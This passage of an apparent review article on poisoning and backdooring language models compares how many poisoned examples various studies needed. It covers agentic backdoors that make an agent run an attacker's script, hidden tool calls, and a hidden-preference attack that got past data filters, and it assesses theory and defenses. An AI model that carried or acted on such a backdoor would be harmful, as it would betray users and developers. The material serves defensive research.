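The number of poisoned examples needed was also nearly constant in fine-tuning. For GPT-3.5-turbo, between 50 and 90 were enough for the language switch to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. According to a formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama-3.1-8B experiments, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed by about three, though they warn that other formulas would fit the same data.

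Later training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the language switch faded slowly as pretraining continued. Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers worked faster. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%, and with Pythia, 2,000 cut it to almost zero. But these examples countered the exact behavior the attacker had planted, and a defender usually doesn't know what that behavior is.

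Souly and colleagues list two main limitations of their study. They did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they studied only a few simple behaviors. More complex behaviors might require more poisoned data.

### Replications with harder behaviors

Both limits mattered when Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested backdoors meant to produce malicious commands instead of gibberish. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's script. They counted an attack on a prompt as successful if at least one of 32 replies contained the malicious command.

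The largest model failed this test on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and on 10.5% when it was a string of rare characters. The rates per reply were 50.9% and 1.8%. Clean post-training hardly weakened the file-path backdoor, whose success rate was 92.0% after the first post-training stage and 92.7% after the last. Larger models were more vulnerable, although all three sizes were trained on the same amount of poisoned data.

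With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five runs. With 2,500, it succeeded on at most 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, medium and large models. Each figure comes from a single run, so the uneven pattern may be chance. Still, 250 documents are evidently not enough for every attack. That number applies to a simple behavior that the researchers measured before post-training.

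Fine-tuning experiments with another agent backdoor also gave a higher threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, in which the attacker tried to plant a hidden tool call. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half the data. Attacks often succeeded with about 1,000 or more. Clean examples helped keep the backdoor secret. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models made the hidden call on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

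Clean data can be necessary for the attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts that mentioned a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German for 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and none of the others.

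Their explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned examples, so training can link the German to the task and ignore the name. In the clean lists, the task appears without the name or the German, which leaves the name as the cue for German. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions did not have this effect.

### What the theorems predict

Theorems that state their bounds in terms of the poisoning rate predict little about poisoned language models. At a poisoning rate of 0.00016%, Kearns and Li's formula gives a forced error of about 0.00016% on ordinary inputs. This is consistent with the experiments of Souly and colleagues, who found no significant change in a poisoned Pythia model's benchmark scores. But the formula does not predict the error on inputs that contain the trigger.

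The targeted bound by Hanneke and colleagues, of order dη, fails in another way. At 20 tokens per parameter, the rate η for a fixed number of documents is inversely proportional to the model's size, so dη is the same for every model if the VC dimension d is about equal to the number of parameters. This resembles a prediction that the number of documents needed is constant. But dη is about 21,000 for 250 documents, which worked, and 8,400 for 100, which failed. Both values are far too large to limit the error, so the formula can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

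Results stated as a number of poisoned examples, rather than a fraction of the data, fit the experiments better. The number that Manoj and Blum show is sufficient does not depend on the size of the clean dataset, which agrees with the runs that used half and twice the usual amount of text. But their number grows with the VC dimension, whereas the number needed in the experiments did not grow between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

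Clarke and colleagues offer a toy regression model that also works in counts. The share of the planted behavior that appears when the trigger is present is

*L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)),*

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the behavior to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3% of the behavior. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises this to 76%. With only 100 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data gets it above about 6%. The formula therefore captures both the minimum count and the help from clean data, although it can't explain why a large enough amount of poison sometimes works by itself.

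Fitting one or a few results does not confirm any of these theories. Clarke and colleagues chose their constants for illustration, and Manoj and Blum's theorem doesn't explain why the threshold lies between 100 and 250 instead of at 10 or 10,000. Alternatively, larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples may happen to offset the extra clean text they train on. Testing the theories properly would require predicting the threshold for a new behavior before running the experiment.

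The share of training text that is poisoned still matters for overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining text and found that perplexity on clean text increased roughly in proportion to a power of ε. They prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with ε around a well-defined optimum, the power should generally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured powers were not whole numbers. In a simplified model, they get fractional powers when rare examples carry much of the useful information. With a power of one half, a tenth of the poison would still do about a third of the damage.

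### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuning attack that gives a model a hidden preference for a chosen person, country or religion. The poisoned data consists of short answers to everyday requests, and the answers don't visibly promote the target. The attack survived 11 data-level defenses, including filters. In some tests, the defender knew the target and exactly how the poison had entered the data. In another, a second model paraphrased every answer.

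The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini, after training on the defended data, named the target when asked for its favorite in some category. Models trained on clean data almost never named it. The informed judge is a language model given a full description of the attack, and the trained classifier learned from labeled examples of the poison. Random deletion, which removed 10% of the examples, was a control but is counted among the 11 defenses.

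| Defense | Reagan | Catholicism | United Kingdom | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 78% | 66% | 36% | 59% |
| Informed judge | 68% | 46% | 32% | 55% |
| Paraphrase | 24% | 32% | 52% | 22% |
| Trained classifier | 56% | 34% | 36% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 36% | 57% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 72% | 36% | 65% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 56% | 30% | 49% |

Each figure comes from only 50 questions, so differences of about ten points may be due to chance. But paraphrasing reduced the preference for Reagan from 78% to 24%, so Draganov and colleagues understate its effect when they call it marginal. The classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin, but neither defense worked for every target.

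The paper claims that a defender who knows precisely how the poison was placed still "cannot filter it out", but its experiments don't establish that filtering is impossible. In an impossibility proof like Kearns and Li's, the poisoned data look the same as clean data would under another explanation. Here the poisoned and clean data differ, because only the poisoned data produce the preference. Single examples also carry a weak signal, since the classifier sorted them into five categories with about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

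A weak signal in each example can add up over a whole dataset. Suppose a detector flags 20% of clean examples and 25% of poisoned ones. Among 1,000 examples, it would flag about 200 if all were clean and 250 if all were poisoned, with a standard deviation of about 13. A defender who had measured the flag rate on a comparable clean dataset could then tell that something was wrong, but not which examples to delete.

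The tests also put filters at a disadvantage. Every example in the main datasets was poisoned, so deleting a few percent left only poisoned examples, and outlier filters had no clean majority from which to define what is normal. Draganov and colleagues also applied spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE to the outputs of a general-purpose text encoder rather than those of a network trained on the suspect data. The failures therefore show the limits of these filters, and of deleting individual examples when a whole source is bad.

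This attack depended on the fraction of examples that were poisoned, unlike the backdoors that needed a constant number. In one test, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This is likely because the preference, unlike a backdoor, has no trigger, so every clean answer to a similar request counteracts it.

Draganov and colleagues advise defenders to audit models after training and to add white-box methods, which examine a model's internal workings, for example by comparing its activity before and after fine-tuning. When their own audits asked models directly about their preferences, a judge found something suspicious in 100% of evaluations of models with the ordinary attack, but also in 30% of evaluations of the clean model. The audits did much worse when the preference appeared only with a trigger.

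### Which data-side defenses carry over

Voting takes a lot of computation at this scale if the defender wants a certificate. To certify any prediction against 250 added documents, Deep Partition Aggregation needs at least 500 models. Splitting 100 billion tokens among them leaves 200 million each, which at 20 tokens per parameter is enough for a model with only 10 million parameters. Hu and colleagues pretrained their largest model in 4.5 days on 16 graphics processors. Training 500 such models on separate datasets of the original size would take 36,000 processor-days and 50 trillion tokens. The defender would also have to run all 500 models to produce each token of a reply.

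A vote among fewer models might still help, even without a certificate. If a defender splits the data at random among ten models, 250 poisoned documents become about 25 per model, well below the 100 that failed to implant a backdoor in the gibberish experiments. The attacker would then need roughly 2,500 documents to backdoor all ten. The poison required would grow with the number of models, much as the tolerable amount grows with the dataset under the Lethal Dose Conjecture. This is an extrapolation from experiments on single models, and each of the ten would train on only a tenth of the data.

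When a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough to poison a model, a filter has to catch nearly all of them if the attacker adds many. To leave only 100, it has to remove 60% of 250 poisoned documents, but 99.6% of 25,000. Hu and colleagues also found that poison works better when it states the trigger's rule in ordinary prose than when it imitates a conversation with an agent. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, ordinary prose succeeded 92.7% of the time and imitated conversations 3.2%. Ordinary prose also has fewer features that a filter could detect. Kaneko's reduction implies that a defender could learn any trigger rule installed through labels alone, but only from labeled triggers, which a filter doesn't have.

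Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for a model to read or rewrite every example, as in the Phantom Transfer tests on 52,000 examples. But a defender who checks each supplier's data separately can miss a backdoor that appears only after the data is mixed. In one test by Clarke and colleagues, training a model only on examples of cheating on tasks, together with an instruction that invited cheating, hardly affected it. Under that instruction, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. The figure rose to 15.7% when only 20% of the data was cheating examples and the rest was clean answers to similar tasks.

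Training a test model on the final mixture would be a safer check. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify a source, such as templates and tags, before combining datasets. They have not tested this, but deleting the users' names from all the number lists eliminated the German backdoor in each of the nine settings they tried.

Provenance checks do not require recognizing poison in the text itself. They are easiest for fine-tuning data, where a developer knows the suppliers and can drop one, and harder for web data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching a training corpus. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents would therefore have to post on about 190,000 pages, which the paper describes as feasible with automated commenting. Quality filters did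 not single out the pages with planted comments. A list of trusted sites is not enough either, because planted comments can appear on reputable sites. A developer would have to separate each site's own text from visitors' text, or leave the comments out.
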